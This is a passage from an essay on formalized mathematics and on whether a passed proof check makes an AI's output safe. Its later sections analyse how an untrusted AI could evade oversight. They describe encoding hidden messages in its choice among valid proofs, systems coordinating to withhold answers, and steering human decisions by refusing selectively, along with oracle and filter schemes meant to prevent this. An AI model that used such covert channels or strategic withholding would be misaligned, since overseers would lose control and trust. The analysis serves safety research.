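Johan Commelin, then at the University of Freiburg, led the project with Adam Topaz. Scholze was seriously worried about only one technical result, Theorem 9.4 in his lecture notes, so Commelin started there. Commelin (2023) recounts in *Liquid Tensor Experiment* that formalizing the statement alone took him a month. About 15 people then helped prove it, finishing at the end of May 2021. Deriving the main theorem from it took until July 2022.

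The group worked from a *blueprint*, a detailed plan written in ordinary mathematical language for people who are formalizing a proof. It works like this:

1. Someone who knows the proof breaks it into small definitions and lemmas, and writes out how to prove each one.
2. Software by Patrick Massot links each entry to its Lean version and draws a network showing which entries depend on which.
3. Contributors choose entries that suit their expertise and write the Lean proofs.
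4. The network changes colour as they finish, so everyone can see what remains.

Bhavik Mehta, then a graduate student, took on an entry called Gordan's lemma because it was close to his field, and spent a week on it. The lemma is that, for systems of inequalities such as 0 ≤ y ≤ 2x, every whole-number solution is a sum of solutions from a finite list. Here the list is (1, 0), (1, 1) and (1, 2), and the solution (3, 5), for example, is (1, 1) + (1, 2) + (1, 2).

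### What changed in the proof

The hardest ingredient to formalize was Breen–Deligne resolutions, a tool for computing Ext groups. Proving that they exist takes results from homotopy theory that nobody had put into Lean. *Liquid Tensor Experiment*, a progress report from the Lean community, explains how the team avoided these resolutions by using Q′, an older and more elementary construction by Saunders Mac Lane. Q′ shares their two most important properties. It is defined uniformly for every group, and applying it to the direct sum of two groups gives essentially the direct sum of the two results. Q′ lacks a third useful property, so the team needed an extra lemma: if Ext^i(Q′(A), B) = 0 for all i ≥ 0, then Ext^i(A, B) = 0 for all i ≥ 0. They knew of no published version.

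This meets the second test, since the proof turned out not to need Breen–Deligne resolutions, and arguably meets the first too. The project also corrected several errors, including one about quotient norms that had Scholze "sweating a little bit" for a day and another about a hypothesis of a lemma. Both needed only small repairs, but Scholze said they were exactly the kind of oversight he had feared, because the argument would have failed if certain constants had been much different.

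Scholze said he learned "what actually makes the proof work" from the formalization. At one point his proof replaces the real numbers by certain series with whole-number coefficients, and he had not understood why this was necessary. The difficulty comes from non-convex shapes, which contain some pairs of points but not the whole line segment between them. For example, the points (x, y) with √|x| + √|y| ≤ 1 form a star with sides that curve inwards. It contains (1, 0) and (0, 1) but not the point halfway between them, where the sum is about 1.41. While the group was formalizing Gordan's lemma and the geometry around it, Scholze realized that the key step turns a non-convex problem about real numbers into a convex one about whole numbers.

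He had written a correct proof, then, without knowing why it worked. A restricted AI is not the only author who can do that.

### Working on a part without grasping the whole

Commelin and Topaz (2023), in *Abstraction Boundaries and Spec Driven Development in Pure Mathematics*, attribute much of the project's success to *abstraction boundaries*, which separate what an object does from how it is built. For example, anyone can use the fact that every whole number above 1 is a product of primes in only one way, without remembering how to prove it.

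Lean enforces such boundaries strictly. A contributor can state a lemma and leave a placeholder for the proof, and everyone else can use the lemma immediately. The team did this with the Ext groups, listing the properties these groups should have before anyone had defined the groups themselves. The team later had to change the definition to cover more general objects. Proofs that used only the listed properties should still work after such a change, and Lean flags any that do not.

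Boundaries also helped people judge whether the final statement meant what it should. The statement depends on more than a thousand definitions, too many to check by hand, so the group published short files of familiar facts that the definitions satisfy. One file includes a nonzero Ext group, so nobody had made the theorem trivial by defining every Ext group as zero. The files are good evidence, but not proof, that the definitions are right.

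Commelin and Topaz claim that contributors to a formalization project no longer need to remember, "or even understand", its whole context. This can aid understanding, because a proof can involve too much to keep in mind at once. Scholze said that while looking for the proof he could not keep all its objects in his "RAM", and he thought readers would have the same trouble. Lean keeps track of side conditions and of assumptions that a paper might state once, twenty pages earlier, which leaves people free to think about the ideas.

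But a boundary can also replace understanding, because a dozen people can finish a proof that hardly any of them could explain. Gordan's lemma shows both effects. Mehta could formalize it without following the rest of the argument, and the lemma explained something only to someone who already knew the rest.

### The Freiman–Ruzsa and Fermat projects

In November 2023, Timothy Gowers, Ben Green, Freddie Manners and Terence Tao proved a case of the polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture. Their result concerns strings of n zeros and ones, added position by position with 1 + 1 = 0. For a non-empty set A of such strings, let A + A be the set of all sums of two members. If A + A is at most K times as large as A, then A can be covered by at most 2K¹² shifted copies of a single subgroup no larger than A. This means that a set that grows little under addition is close to a very regular one.

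Volunteers formalized the proof in about three weeks. *The Equational Theories Project* describes how Tao posted lists of open tasks on a discussion site and recorded who claimed each one. The group spent much of its effort in the first few days choosing a formal framework for entropy, a measure of uncertainty that the proof uses throughout. Contributors later formalized an argument by Jyun-Jie Liao that improves the theorem by lowering the exponent from 12 to 11, but the idea was Liao's and not obviously a product of the formalization. The project's clearest gain is the division of the proof into parts.

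Kevin Buzzard leads a project to formalize a modern proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. In late 2024, he reported that work on its prerequisites had exposed a mistake in a 1960s paper by Norbert Roby that a good deal of later theory relied on. Experts soon found another argument for what they needed. The episode meets the third test and involved a text specialists had trusted for decades, but it gives little indication of whether more people can now explain Fermat's Last Theorem.

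### Twenty-two million implications

The Equational Theories Project, which began in September 2024, had no existing proof to follow. It covered the 4,694 simplest laws that an operation ◇ can obey, those that use ◇ at most four times. One is x ◇ y = y ◇ x. Another, x = y ◇ (z ◇ (x ◇ (y ◇ z))), holds exactly when ◇ behaves like ordinary subtraction. For each ordered pair of different laws, the participants asked whether the first implies the second, a total of 4,694 × 4,693 = 22,028,942 questions. They had answered them all by April 2025.

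About 37% of the implications are true. Most of these followed from others, because if one law implies a second and the second implies a third, the first implies the third. Reversing the order of every product in a true implication also gives a true implication. That left 10,657 implications to prove directly in Lean and 586,925 to refute.

Automated provers could supply all the direct proofs, and people wrote very few by hand. Computer searches through small multiplication tables and simple formulas refuted most of the false implications. Perhaps two dozen each needed their own delicate construction. The hardest took several months and just over 4,000 lines of Lean to refute.

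Some of the refutations explain why an implication fails. The law x ◇ y = y ◇ x only swaps terms, so using it never changes how often each letter appears. It therefore cannot imply x = x ◇ y, which has a y on only one side, and the same argument rules out many other implications. The participants also wrote a human-readable proof of one result whose known proofs had all come from computers. They discovered a family of structures, the weak central groupoids, whose finite examples all seem to have n² or 2n² members, though they could not prove this. A small neural network trained on 1% of the answers predicted the rest with 99.3% accuracy, so there may be further patterns that nobody has put into words.

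These ideas came largely from the questions that automation did not settle first. The participants concede in the project's report that by using automated provers so early, they may have missed more interesting proofs that people could read. To show what one law does not imply, they happened to develop a theory before they found finite counterexamples that made it unnecessary. They write that they would never have found the theory if they had found the counterexamples first.

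### Who learned, and from what

A sceptic can accept all these gains without crediting the certificates for them. Peter Woit, a mathematical physicist at Columbia University, recalls in *Various Math Items* that he first took Scholze's challenge for a clever plot to get other people to work out the details of a very complicated proof, with the computer check as the excuse. He thought the check was unlikely to succeed, and later admitted that he had been wrong about that.

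Scholze's comments fit the rest of Woit's guess fairly well. He said that watching the group translate his manuscript line by line and catch small slips had radically changed his confidence in the argument. He said the second half of the project, which produced the certificate for the full theorem, had added nothing, though he was already completely confident by then. His insight about convexity also came while people were still writing.

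The benefits were also unevenly spread. After the first half of the project, Scholze asked who understood the proof besides its authors, and guessed that the computer did, "as does Johan Commelin". He was partly joking, and other contributors may have understood more than he knew, but he named only one of the roughly 15 people who had worked on the project over six months.

But the labour and the checking are hard to separate. Commelin says that Lean greatly helped his understanding, which grew gradually throughout the project. Every time he wrote a step, the software either accepted it or showed him what was missing. A seminar audience might have missed the problem with quotient norms, since audiences had accepted wrong arguments from Scholze before. So the sceptic seems right about the final certificate, but less so about the thousands of small checks before it.

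### When AI does the writing

If people learn mainly by writing, they should learn much less when a machine writes for them. Having a machine do the writing has quickly become normal. According to the abstract of a talk in EPFL's *IC Colloquium*, AI went in roughly a year from barely being able to formalize undergraduate-level statements to formalizing whole papers and textbooks.

The best-documented example is about packing equal balls in eight dimensions. In 2016, Maryna Viazovska proved that no arrangement is denser than the E₈ lattice packing, which fills π⁴/384 of the space, or about 25%. Henry Cohn and Noam Elkies had shown that any function with certain properties gives an upper limit on the density. Viazovska constructed a "magic" function for which this limit equals the density of E₈.

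The Lean community's *The Sphere Packing Project* traces the formalization to Sidharth Hariharan, an undergraduate who wanted to learn this mathematics from Viazovska by formalizing it in Lean. They began in early 2024. Seewoo Lee was among those who joined later, and the team adopted Lee's more algebraic proof of the last step because it looked easier to formalize. The project was already doing well on the fourth and fifth tests.

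In January 2026, the start-up Math, Inc. told Hariharan that its AI system Gauss had finished the formalization. Hariharan, Birkbeck and colleagues (2026), in *Progress in Formalizing Sphere Packing in Dimension 8*, report that Gauss worked from the team's blueprint and Lean code and needed only five days. Gauss expanded the code from about 20,000 lines to 80,000, and a later pass cut it to 60,000. The code repeated arguments that a person would have turned into a lemma. Some proofs were hundreds of lines long, and others proved facts as trivial as 4 = 2 + 2. In April 2026, the team was still investigating how closely the result follows their intended proof.

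Avigad (2026), in *Mathematicians in the Age of AI*, calls the formalization on its own "close to worthless", because nobody had doubted Viazovska's theorem. The participants had wanted to understand her results better and to build a library for later work. Avigad is Hariharan's doctoral adviser and hardly neutral, but the team also wrote in its own paper that Gauss's direct route did not fully serve these aims. The loss was also personal, since the team had set aside part of the formalization for a student's undergraduate thesis, according to Scientific American's *What happens when AI starts checking mathematicians' work*.

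This supports the sceptic, though it isn't a clean test, because people had worked on the project for almost two years before Gauss finished it and much of the learning had already happened. Gauss also helped with some of the mathematics. In 2025, an earlier version of Gauss proved a fact about a contour integral that the team had struggled with for months. The final code also contains a general theorem about modular forms that was planned in the blueprint but that the main result did not need.

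The 24-dimensional case came closer to needing no human labour. Math, Inc. says it gave Gauss only the published paper, which the system turned into about 120,000 lines of Lean. The code passed its checks, but nobody has reported that it led to a simpler proof or revealed an unnecessary assumption. Such a check would be much more useful when the author doubts the proof. An AI could have relieved Scholze's worry about his theorem in days, though he might then never have looked closely at Gordan's lemma.

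The eight-dimensional case also suggests a way to use restricted AI. People could write the blueprint and state every lemma, and the system would only fill in the proofs. Readers could then follow the argument in the blueprint, even if the proofs were unreadable and the system had no information about its readers. Gauss is not a restricted AI, since it is built on a language model, but it filled in a plan that people had written. This arrangement requires people to have a plan, which no person had for the Riemann hypothesis. It also fails if the system departs from the plan, which is why the team's unfinished comparison matters.

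The team now meets every week to shorten, generalize and reorganize what Gauss wrote, and may regain some of the lost learning by doing so. Hariharan and colleagues found cleaning up the code harder than generating it. Avigad recounts that the project's leaders feared Math, Inc. would declare the formalization done, leaving nobody with a reason to revise it. The company has since promised to help with the revision.

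## Whether a passed check is enough for safe use

An engineer who needs a battery or a mathematician who needs a lemma may be content with a result that nobody understands. If so, restricted AI could be useful without explaining anything, and the dilemma about readable answers would hardly matter. This assumes that an output that passes a sound check is safe to use, whatever the system that produced it was trying to do.

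A passed check is enough for safe use of some outputs but not others. It depends on whether everything that passes the check is harmless, and on how much choice the system has among the answers that pass. A system has very little choice when it can answer only yes or no, but it can have a great deal when it produces a proof that people read, a program that they run or a device that they build.

### One bit from a sealed box

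The most cautious design is the Zermelo–Fraenkel provability oracle, which Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, described in a dialogue between two characters, Alice and Bob. Alice wants an AI that only answers questions, sealed in a chamber on the Moon. Bob keeps finding ways it could still influence people, and she keeps restricting what it can send out. In the final version, people choose a theorem in advance, and the AI sends a proof in Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory to a verifier. Nobody ever sees the proof, only the verifier's output, which is 1 if the proof is valid and 0 if it is not. Thermite then destroys the verifier.

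If the verifier has no bugs, the AI cannot produce a false 1. It can only supply a valid proof or fail to. Bob agrees that the system might work but thinks it is now useless. His research group rarely knows exactly which theorem it wants proved, because most of its work goes into thinking up the theorems. He guesses that such a box would put some fields of mathematics decades ahead, but his own perhaps only a week or a month. Letting the AI suggest theorems would make it more useful, but Bob would worry again that its suggestions could influence which AI people build next.

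Alice's example of a question for the oracle was whether the Riemann hypothesis is provable. People now know that it is. The Lean and Mathlib communities in effect gave the oracle's answer, a 1, when they declared their "full confidence" in the proof a day after its release. That single bit is valuable because it settles Robin's inequality and everything else that mathematicians had derived from the hypothesis.

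With only the bit, people could not have used the proof itself. In the comments on Christiano's *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* (2010), a reader asked what anyone could do with a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that they couldn't do by assuming it. Another replied that proving such a result usually means finding deeper structures. Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, for instance, made great progress on a more general conjecture, which others proved in full a few years later. Sernau's shorter proof and Axiom's extension of the method likewise required Alpöge's files.

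Once the verifier was gone, nobody could have repeated the check, and after the kernel bugs of 2026 people would want to. Breitner (2026) writes in *Riemann con leche* that he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone asked it to. That is reassuring about current agents, but Yudkowsky's oracle is meant for an AI that might try without being asked.

So "useless" was too strong for mathematics. But Bob wanted a way to protect the world from other dangerous AI, and the Riemann proof doesn't help with that. His reason also still holds. The Riemann hypothesis was an ideal question for an oracle because it dates from 1859 and Mathlib already contained a definition of it. Torres notes that OpenAI released 377 results in October, most of them from a single prompt. As proofs become easier to produce, an oracle's usefulness depends more on people having precise questions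 to ask.

### Freedom of choice

People usually want the proof, program or design itself, not just to know that one exists. This lets the system select any answer that would pass the check.

Suppose the task is to find different whole numbers from 1 to 8 that add up to 9. Seven sets qualify: 1 + 8, 2 + 7, 3 + 6, 4 + 5, 1 + 2 + 6, 1 + 3 + 5 and 2 + 3 + 4. All seven are correct, but a system that picks freely among them could use its choice to send one of seven messages to somebody who knows the code. In general, if N answers pass the check, the choice among them can carry up to log₂ N bits, or about 2.8 bits here.

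Proofs leave much more room for hidden information. If 20 lemmas can come in any order, there are about 2.4 × 10^18 possible orders, so the order alone can carry 61 bits. If every one of Alpöge's 17 million lines had offered a choice between two equally valid forms, the choices could have held about two megabytes, as much text as several novels. At the same rate, the 76,000-line version could hold about 1,600 words. There is no sign that Claude hid anything in either proof, but a kernel would have accepted the files even if Claude had.

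Christiano worried that a valid proof of the Riemann hypothesis might contain an encoded threat that tricks its readers into giving the system more influence, and that a program that correctly predicts the motion of galaxies might also be a destructive AI. The independent-audit argument implies that keeping the system ignorant of people helps with the threat. It helps much less with the program, which can do harm without persuading anybody.

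A Lean proof can pose both dangers, because Lean files can run code on the computer that compiles them. So the dozens of people who compiled Alpöge's proof were also running a program that nobody had read in full.

### Accepting only one answer

People can add conditions until only one answer passes, which leaves the system no choice of answer. For the sums, asking for the first of the shortest answers is enough.

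| Condition | Answers that pass | Bits of choice |
|---|---|---|
| Different numbers from 1 to 8 that add up to 9 | 7 | 2.8 |
| As few numbers as possible | 4 (1 + 8, 2 + 7, 3 + 6, 4 + 5) | 2 |
| First in numerical order | 1 (1 + 8) | 0 |

The rule is arbitrary, but people fix it before the system starts, so the system has no say in which correct answer they receive.

Christiano described how to extract such an answer from a system that may send only yes or no. A filter receives the system's proofs, checks them and tells people only whether it got a valid one of the kind they asked for. For a proof written in zeros and ones, the questions go like this:

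1. Is there a proof one digit long? If not, is there one with two digits, or three, and so on until the filter reports a yes?
2. Is there a proof of that length that begins with 0? If not, it has to begin with 1.
3. With the first digit settled, can the second be 0? People go on like this until they have written out the whole proof themselves.

This can take two questions per digit. Christiano also mentions a method that needs only about 80 questions for a proof with a trillion digits. This method adds random conditions, each met by about half of all possible proofs. If 1,024 proofs would pass the check, ten such conditions leave about one. The system can then send that proof in full, because the random conditions have already determined which proof it is.

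All this depends on being able to trust a "no", which comes without a certificate. Confirming that 1 + 8 is the first of the shortest answers requires ruling out only 14 earlier candidates: the eight single numbers and the pairs from 1 + 2 to 1 + 7. A proof of 100 binary digits has about 1.3 × 10^30 shorter candidates. The claim that no earlier proof exists belongs to the class *coNP*, which contains the questions whose "no" answers have short certificates. Most researchers expect that many "yes" answers to these questions, such as "yes, no earlier proof exists", have no short certificate.

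*Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI?* suggests checking these claims with an interactive proof, in which the verifier asks unpredictable questions. In principle this works for any problem that a program could solve with limited memory, however long it took. Finding the first of the shortest certificates is such a problem, because a program can go through the candidates in order and reuse the same memory for each. But it is unclear how much work the prover would have to do, and it may be too much even for a very capable AI. For a statement like the Riemann hypothesis, people cannot even guess how long the shortest proof is. Sernau's version is far shorter than Alpöge's, but there is no reason to think it is the shortest possible.

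### Refusing to answer

Christiano tried to avoid this by accepting the shortest proof the system could find. Each question would go to a new system, which people would release if it supplied a proof and destroy if it didn't. If every system cared about its own release more than anything that happened later, it would supply a proof whenever it could. Readers objected that the systems might coordinate without communicating, each withholding a short proof so that a longer and more harmful one would be accepted. Christiano disputed this at first, but later added a note to the post saying the scheme "doesn't work at all".

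A checker cannot stop an AI from refusing to answer. If an AI can answer 20 questions but chooses whether to answer each one, it can produce more than a million different patterns of answers and refusals.

An AI that gives only correct proofs can still determine which design gets built by choosing which proofs to give. Suppose engineers ask for a proof that one bridge design is sound, and plan to ask about a second design only if they don't get one. If the AI can prove both designs sound, it can get the second one built by withholding the proof for the first.

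*Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI?* treats this as a potentially fatal obstacle and offers two partial remedies. People can stop using an AI that seems to be withholding answers, though they need some idea of how hard the questions are to suspect this. They can also decide beforehand which question will follow each possible reply. The engineers had done that, and the AI still chose their bridge, but it was limited to outcomes they had already considered. The AI can also choose how long to take to reply, but that choice is easier to remove. Christiano's filter does so by always reporting after exactly ten minutes.

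Restricting the AI's information does help. The AI can gain from staying silent only if it can predict what its users will do next, which would be hard for a system with no information about people.

### Properties that nobody checked

Even when the system has no choice, the one answer that passes the check may be harmful. If nearly every cure for cancer also killed people in some other way, the first cure on the list would probably do so too, although nobody had picked it for that reason. In two real cases from cryptography, a published check passed, but people disputed something it did not cover. The suspect in both was a government agency, but the same reasoning applies to an untrusted AI.

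Dual_EC is a method for generating random numbers that NIST, the US standards agency, published in 2006. It uses two fixed points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve, a kind of curve whose points can be added together. Multiplying a point by a whole number is easy, but working out the number from the result is practically impossible. The generator keeps a secret number s. It outputs sQ and uses sP to make its next secret number. (The real standard converts the points to numbers and drops a few digits.)

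Now suppose that whoever chose the points made P equal to dQ for some number d. Then

sP = s(dQ) = d(sQ).

Anyone who knows d can multiply an output by it to get the next secret number, and then predict everything that follows. For example, using ordinary numbers, if Q is 5 and d is 3, then P is 15. A secret number of 4 gives the output 20, and the next secret number is 3 × 20 = 60. With ordinary numbers anyone could find d by dividing P by Q, but on an elliptic curve only the person who chose the points is likely to know it.

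Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson pointed this out at a conference in August 2007. NIST replied that there was no evidence that anyone had the secret numbers. It withdrew the method in 2014, after leaked documents increased suspicion of the National Security Agency (NSA). Cook (2026), in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves*, states flatly that the NSA inserted a backdoor.

A program could follow the Dual_EC standard exactly and pass every test of compliance, yet whoever held d could still predict its output. A restricted AI could also design such a method, since setting P equal to dQ takes only mathematics. The AI's ignorance of people would offer no protection once someone else obtained d.

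The second dispute concerned a set of elliptic curves that NIST adopted in 2000 and that much of the web now relies on. Their constants are not the ones in Dual_EC, as *Bounty to Recover NIST’s Elliptic Curve Seeds* (2023) stresses. Each curve has the form

y² = x³ − 3x + b (mod p),

and a badly chosen b might make it weak. To show that nobody had picked b directly, the standard derives it from a published seed, using a function that scrambles its input and is practically impossible to reverse. Anyone could repeat the calculation, so the curves counted as "verifiably at random". But the NSA had supplied the seeds with no explanation, according to Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026). The check confirmed that each b came from its seed, and left open how the NSA had chosen the seed. Someone who knew of a flaw that affects one curve in a billion could have tried a billion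 seeds and published one that worked.

In October 2026, a team at Anthropic used Claude to find out where the seeds came from. Valsorda reproduced the procedure and explains it in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (2026). The NSA had started an ordinary random-number function from the time on a computer's clock, then tried each 20 bytes of output as a seed until one gave a valid curve. The widely used curve P-256 comes from the 1,842nd attempt in a run that began at 01:52:34 UTC on August 16, 1997. Jerry Solinas, the NSA employee credited with the seeds, had remembered making them from a joke sentence.

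This explanation limits how much choice the NSA can have had. The years 1997 and 1998 contain about 63 million seconds. Even if the agency could have started at any of them and taken any of the first 16 suitable curves each time, it would have had about a billion options, or barely 30 bits of choice. The attack that critics had described needed 70 bits. With 30 bits, the probability of finding a curve with a flaw that affects only one in 2^70 is about one in a trillion.

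The procedure yields roughly twice as many valid seeds as were published, and nobody knows why the NSA left out the rest. Valsorda allowed for this by counting 16 curves per starting time. People can therefore rule out the feared attack without fully understanding how the NSA chose, because they know it had few options. The same approach could work for an opaque AI if its users can show that it had few possible answers.

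### Programs and devices

A proof about a program can leave open some of the choices the program makes each time it runs. Suppose people have proved that a program lists customers in order of age. If ten customers are all 40, it can list those ten in 3,628,800 different orders, and could use the order to leak almost 22 bits of a password. The proof would still hold. Requiring ties to stay in their original order would prevent this leak, but somebody has to think of adding that requirement.

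AlphaDev's sorting program has only one correct output for each input, because it sorts plain numbers and two equal numbers look the same in either order. It also has no access to anything else, and for a program like this, a passed check is close to enough. Large trained networks are at the other extreme. Cryptographers have proved, under standard assumptions, that some of them can contain hidden behaviour that no practical test would reveal.

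The problem is worse for devices, because a physical object always has properties that its specification leaves out. A battery may hold the required charge but also give off poisonous fumes. Thompson's evolved circuit passed its tests while relying on physical quirks of one chip. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) mentions an attack that adds a hidden capacitor, a component that stores charge, to a computer chip. A rare instruction charges the capacitor, which eventually opens a backdoor. A proof that the chip's logical design is correct would not rule this out, because the capacitor isn't part of that design.

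### The case for proof-based safety

Tegmark and Omohundro think that proof is the only protection that could guarantee control of a very capable AI. However intelligent a system becomes, it cannot prove a false theorem or do what is provably impossible. It might persuade, bribe or blackmail a human guard, but none of that works on a proof checker. The checker can also be very short; one for the proof language Metamath takes 300 lines of Python.

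Their plan builds on *proof-carrying code*, which George Necula proposed in the 1990s. In this scheme, a program comes with a proof that it meets a given specification. AI systems would discover useful algorithms, write them as ordinary code and prove that the code meets its specification. People would keep control of the specification, with help from AI, and no AI would write the checker. Secure hardware would run only code that comes with a valid proof. For example, a DNA synthesis machine would make only sequences that had been proved safe.

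They also argue that there is no alternative to proof. A computer has finitely many states, so if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, and a capable enough AI may find that way. A proof must indeed exist if the property holds, but it may be no better than a list of every state, which can be far too long for any computer to check. A system can therefore be safe even if nobody will ever find a usable proof that it is.

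In 2023, the plan also needed provers much stronger than any that existed. The best system Tegmark and Omohundro could cite proved 82.6% of the theorems in a standard collection. After the Riemann proof, the weakness of provers is no longer a convincing objection to the plan.

The specification is a harder problem. Tegmark and Omohundro think it quite easy to specify that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials, but a computer that met this specification could still admit a thief with a stolen password. Andrew Dickson objected more generally on the forum LessWrong in 2024 that a proof guarantees something only about symbols. Proving that a DNA sequence is harmless would require an accurate mathematical model of what it does in a human body, and biologists have nothing close to one. Tegmark and Omohundro do list related problems as unsolved, including how to bound the error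 in a formal model of a physical device and how to prove that a sensor's reports are true.

The Alignment Research Center's doubt about proofs for large neural networks is a weaker objection to the plan, because Tegmark and Omohundro expect to replace the networks with ordinary code before verifying anything. It is unclear whether people or machines can extract such code from a large network, and nobody has yet done so for a leading model.

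### Proofs attached to single answers

A more modest proposal attaches a proof to each answer instead of to the whole system. Avni, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Super-intelligence Survival Guide*, call this *proof-carrying output*. A named authority publishes a rule φ that a computer can always evaluate. The AI receives signed inputs x and returns an answer y with a proof that φ(x, y) = 1, meaning the answer complies with the rule. Before acting on the answer, the user records an encrypted commitment to the question, the rule, the answer, the proof, the time and the version of the checker in a ledger that nobody can alter. An auditor can then establish who relied on what.

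Avni and colleagues built working versions of their method for tax calculations, self-driving cars and recommendations. Suppose the tax is 20% of income above 10,000, and a statement signed by the employer gives an income of 35,000. The AI returns 5,000, and the proof shows that 0.2 × (35,000 − 10,000) = 5,000. If the employer's statement is false, or the tax authority left a deduction out of its formula, the tax is wrong even though the proof is valid. Avni and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not cover the truth of the inputs, the correctness of the rule or ordinary prose.

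In the tax example only one answer passes the check, so the AI has nothing to choose. But if the AI is driving a car that must stay at least two metres from every other vehicle for the next five seconds, many routes will pass, and the AI picks one. The ledger will show afterwards which route it picked, but that doesn't stop it from picking a bad one.

### When understanding adds protection

If somebody has written down the property that matters, a stronger check usually protects users better than understanding the result does. People get tired, miss things and can be fooled, and a good checker is much less prone to these problems.

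Understanding helps when nobody has written down the property that safe use depends on. A stricter conformity test would not have exposed the problem in Dual_EC, because conforming programs were the ones at risk. Shumow and Ferguson found it by working out how the points P and Q could be related. People could then require, for example, that P and Q come from a public procedure that leaves almost no choice. In cases like this, understanding leads to a better check, which can then be used routinely.

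Understanding a design also helps people notice parts that don't belong. An engineer who can explain what every component of a chip is for will ask about a capacitor that has no purpose. Nobody can do this with Sengupta's radio chips, where an extra metal square added for a bad reason would look like all the others. Engineers would find it through simulation and measurement only if those tests happened to cover its effects.

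Conditions change after a check has passed. A proof that a bridge is sound up to a certain load is still valid when heavier lorries start using the bridge, but it no longer applies. People can rerun the check if they realize one of its assumptions has failed. They are more likely to realize this if they know why the bridge stands up, especially when the assumption is less obvious than a weight limit.

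The protection that understanding gives depends on where the understanding came from. If an AI designs a chip and also explains it, it can invent a plausible purpose for a capacitor, provided it can predict what engineers will believe. Engineers who work out the design themselves avoid this problem, but it may take them months, as it took physicists with a single gravitational-wave detector.

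## What is lost when comprehension is given up

Until recently, people who proved a famous conjecture usually learned a good deal about why it was true, and others could learn it from them. A machine can now supply a proof without anyone learning why the conjecture is true. Mathematicians spent much of 2026 arguing about what they would lose by settling for such proofs, and some of the losses would also affect engineers and AI researchers.

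The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), published on June 2 by a working group of mathematicians and other scholars, warns that automation could permanently destroy some of people's understanding of mathematics. The International Mathematical Union endorsed the declaration. *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), by Tao and 24 other Fields Medal winners, calls solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. It appeared on September 11, three days after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof.

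Terence Tao writes in *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) that solving problems, building theories and training students generally went together, so mathematicians could use the first to measure the rest. Under Goodhart's law, that measure becomes unreliable once somebody aims only at solving problems, as AI companies have a commercial reason to do. Tao therefore replaces the goal of solving as many problems as possible with five stages. People or machines find a proof, verify it and explain it clearly. Other mathematicians then digest and accept it, and finally it becomes part of the standard theory that students learn.

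AI has sped up the first two stages most, so results pile up waiting for the later ones. Tao reports that online problem collections already hold dozens of AI-generated proofs, many of which no expert has volunteered to check and vouch for. The last stage matters outside mathematics because engineers and physicists rely on textbooks and rarely read new research papers, as he said in a talk summarized in the Simons Foundation's *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math* (2026).

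Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, agrees that there is a crisis, but says that many mathematicians, himself included, mainly want to solve problems and value understanding as a means to that end.

### Using a method again

People can adapt a method to a new problem if they know what makes it work. For example, mathematicians understood the disproof of the unit distance conjecture at once. A week later, other people used its ideas to settle the sum-product problem, as Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University recounts in Quanta Magazine's *Live from ICM 2026* (2026).

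That problem asks how many different sums and products the pairs in a set of n numbers can produce, where a number may be paired with itself. The set {1, 2, 3, 4} gives 7 sums and 9 products, while {1, 2, 4, 8} gives 10 sums and 7 products. Evenly spaced numbers have few sums, and numbers that keep doubling have few products. Paul Erdős and Endre Szemerédi conjectured that every large set has close to n² sums or close to n² products, but this turned out to be false.

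An older case shows why the kind of proof matters. In 1824, Niels Henrik Abel proved that no general formula built from ordinary arithmetic and roots solves equations of degree five. Évariste Galois then found the reason in the symmetries among an equation's solutions. His theory explains why x⁵ − 2 = 0 has a solution that can be written with arithmetic and roots, the fifth root of 2, while x⁵ − x − 1 = 0 has none. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) points out that mathematicians have largely forgotten Abel's original proof, whereas Galois's ideas transformed algebra.

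These cases show what people gain from understanding a method. What they lose by not understanding one is harder to document, since nobody can list the theorems that people failed to find. Machines may also make up for some of this loss by adapting methods themselves, as AI helped Axiom do with the Riemann proof.

### Asking the right question

Cohn (2026), in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, argues that people cannot just ask the questions and leave machines to answer them, because people who lack the relevant understanding do not know what they need to ask. The answer they get may then be correct but irrelevant.

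Suppose a clinic asks for the order of patients that gives the shortest average wait. Three patients need 5, 10 and 60 minutes. Seen in that order, they wait 0, 5 and 15 minutes, an average of under 7. In the reverse order, the average is over 43. A machine could prove that taking the shortest cases first is always best by this measure. But if short cases keep arriving, the patient who needs an hour may wait all day. A manager who understands that the rule works by postponing long cases will expect this, but one who knows only that the proof is valid may not find out until a patient has had the long wait. Once somebody notices the problem, the clinic can add a limit on the longest wait and ask again.

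In pure mathematics, the answer to a problem may be less useful than what mathematicians learn while looking for it. Kontorovich says that the truth of Fermat's Last Theorem has few consequences by itself. But work on the theorem led mathematicians to number systems in which factorization is not unique. For example, if √−5 is added to the integers, 6 equals both 2 × 3 and (1 + √−5)(1 − √−5), and none of these factors can be broken down further. An oracle that only confirmed the theorem in 1800 would not have revealed these number systems.

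The Leiden working group also fears that people will start choosing questions because machines can answer them, and the incentive to do so already exists. Kontorovich notes that an AI given a thousand problems needs to solve only one in a hundred to produce ten good papers, which would be an excellent year for a mathematician. It is not yet clear whether this will distort the subject. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, suggests that a flood of machine results may instead force mathematicians to think harder about what is worth understanding.

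### Intellectual debt

Outside mathematics, people have long used things before they could explain them. The legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain calls the result *intellectual debt*, which people build up when they accept answers without looking for the theory behind them (*Intellectual Debt*, Zittrain, 2019). The name comes from technical debt, the future trouble that programmers create when they patch software quickly instead of redesigning it. Zittrain's chapter of the same title (2022) gives the example of aspirin, which came into use in the late 19th century, about a hundred years before scientists could explain how it works.

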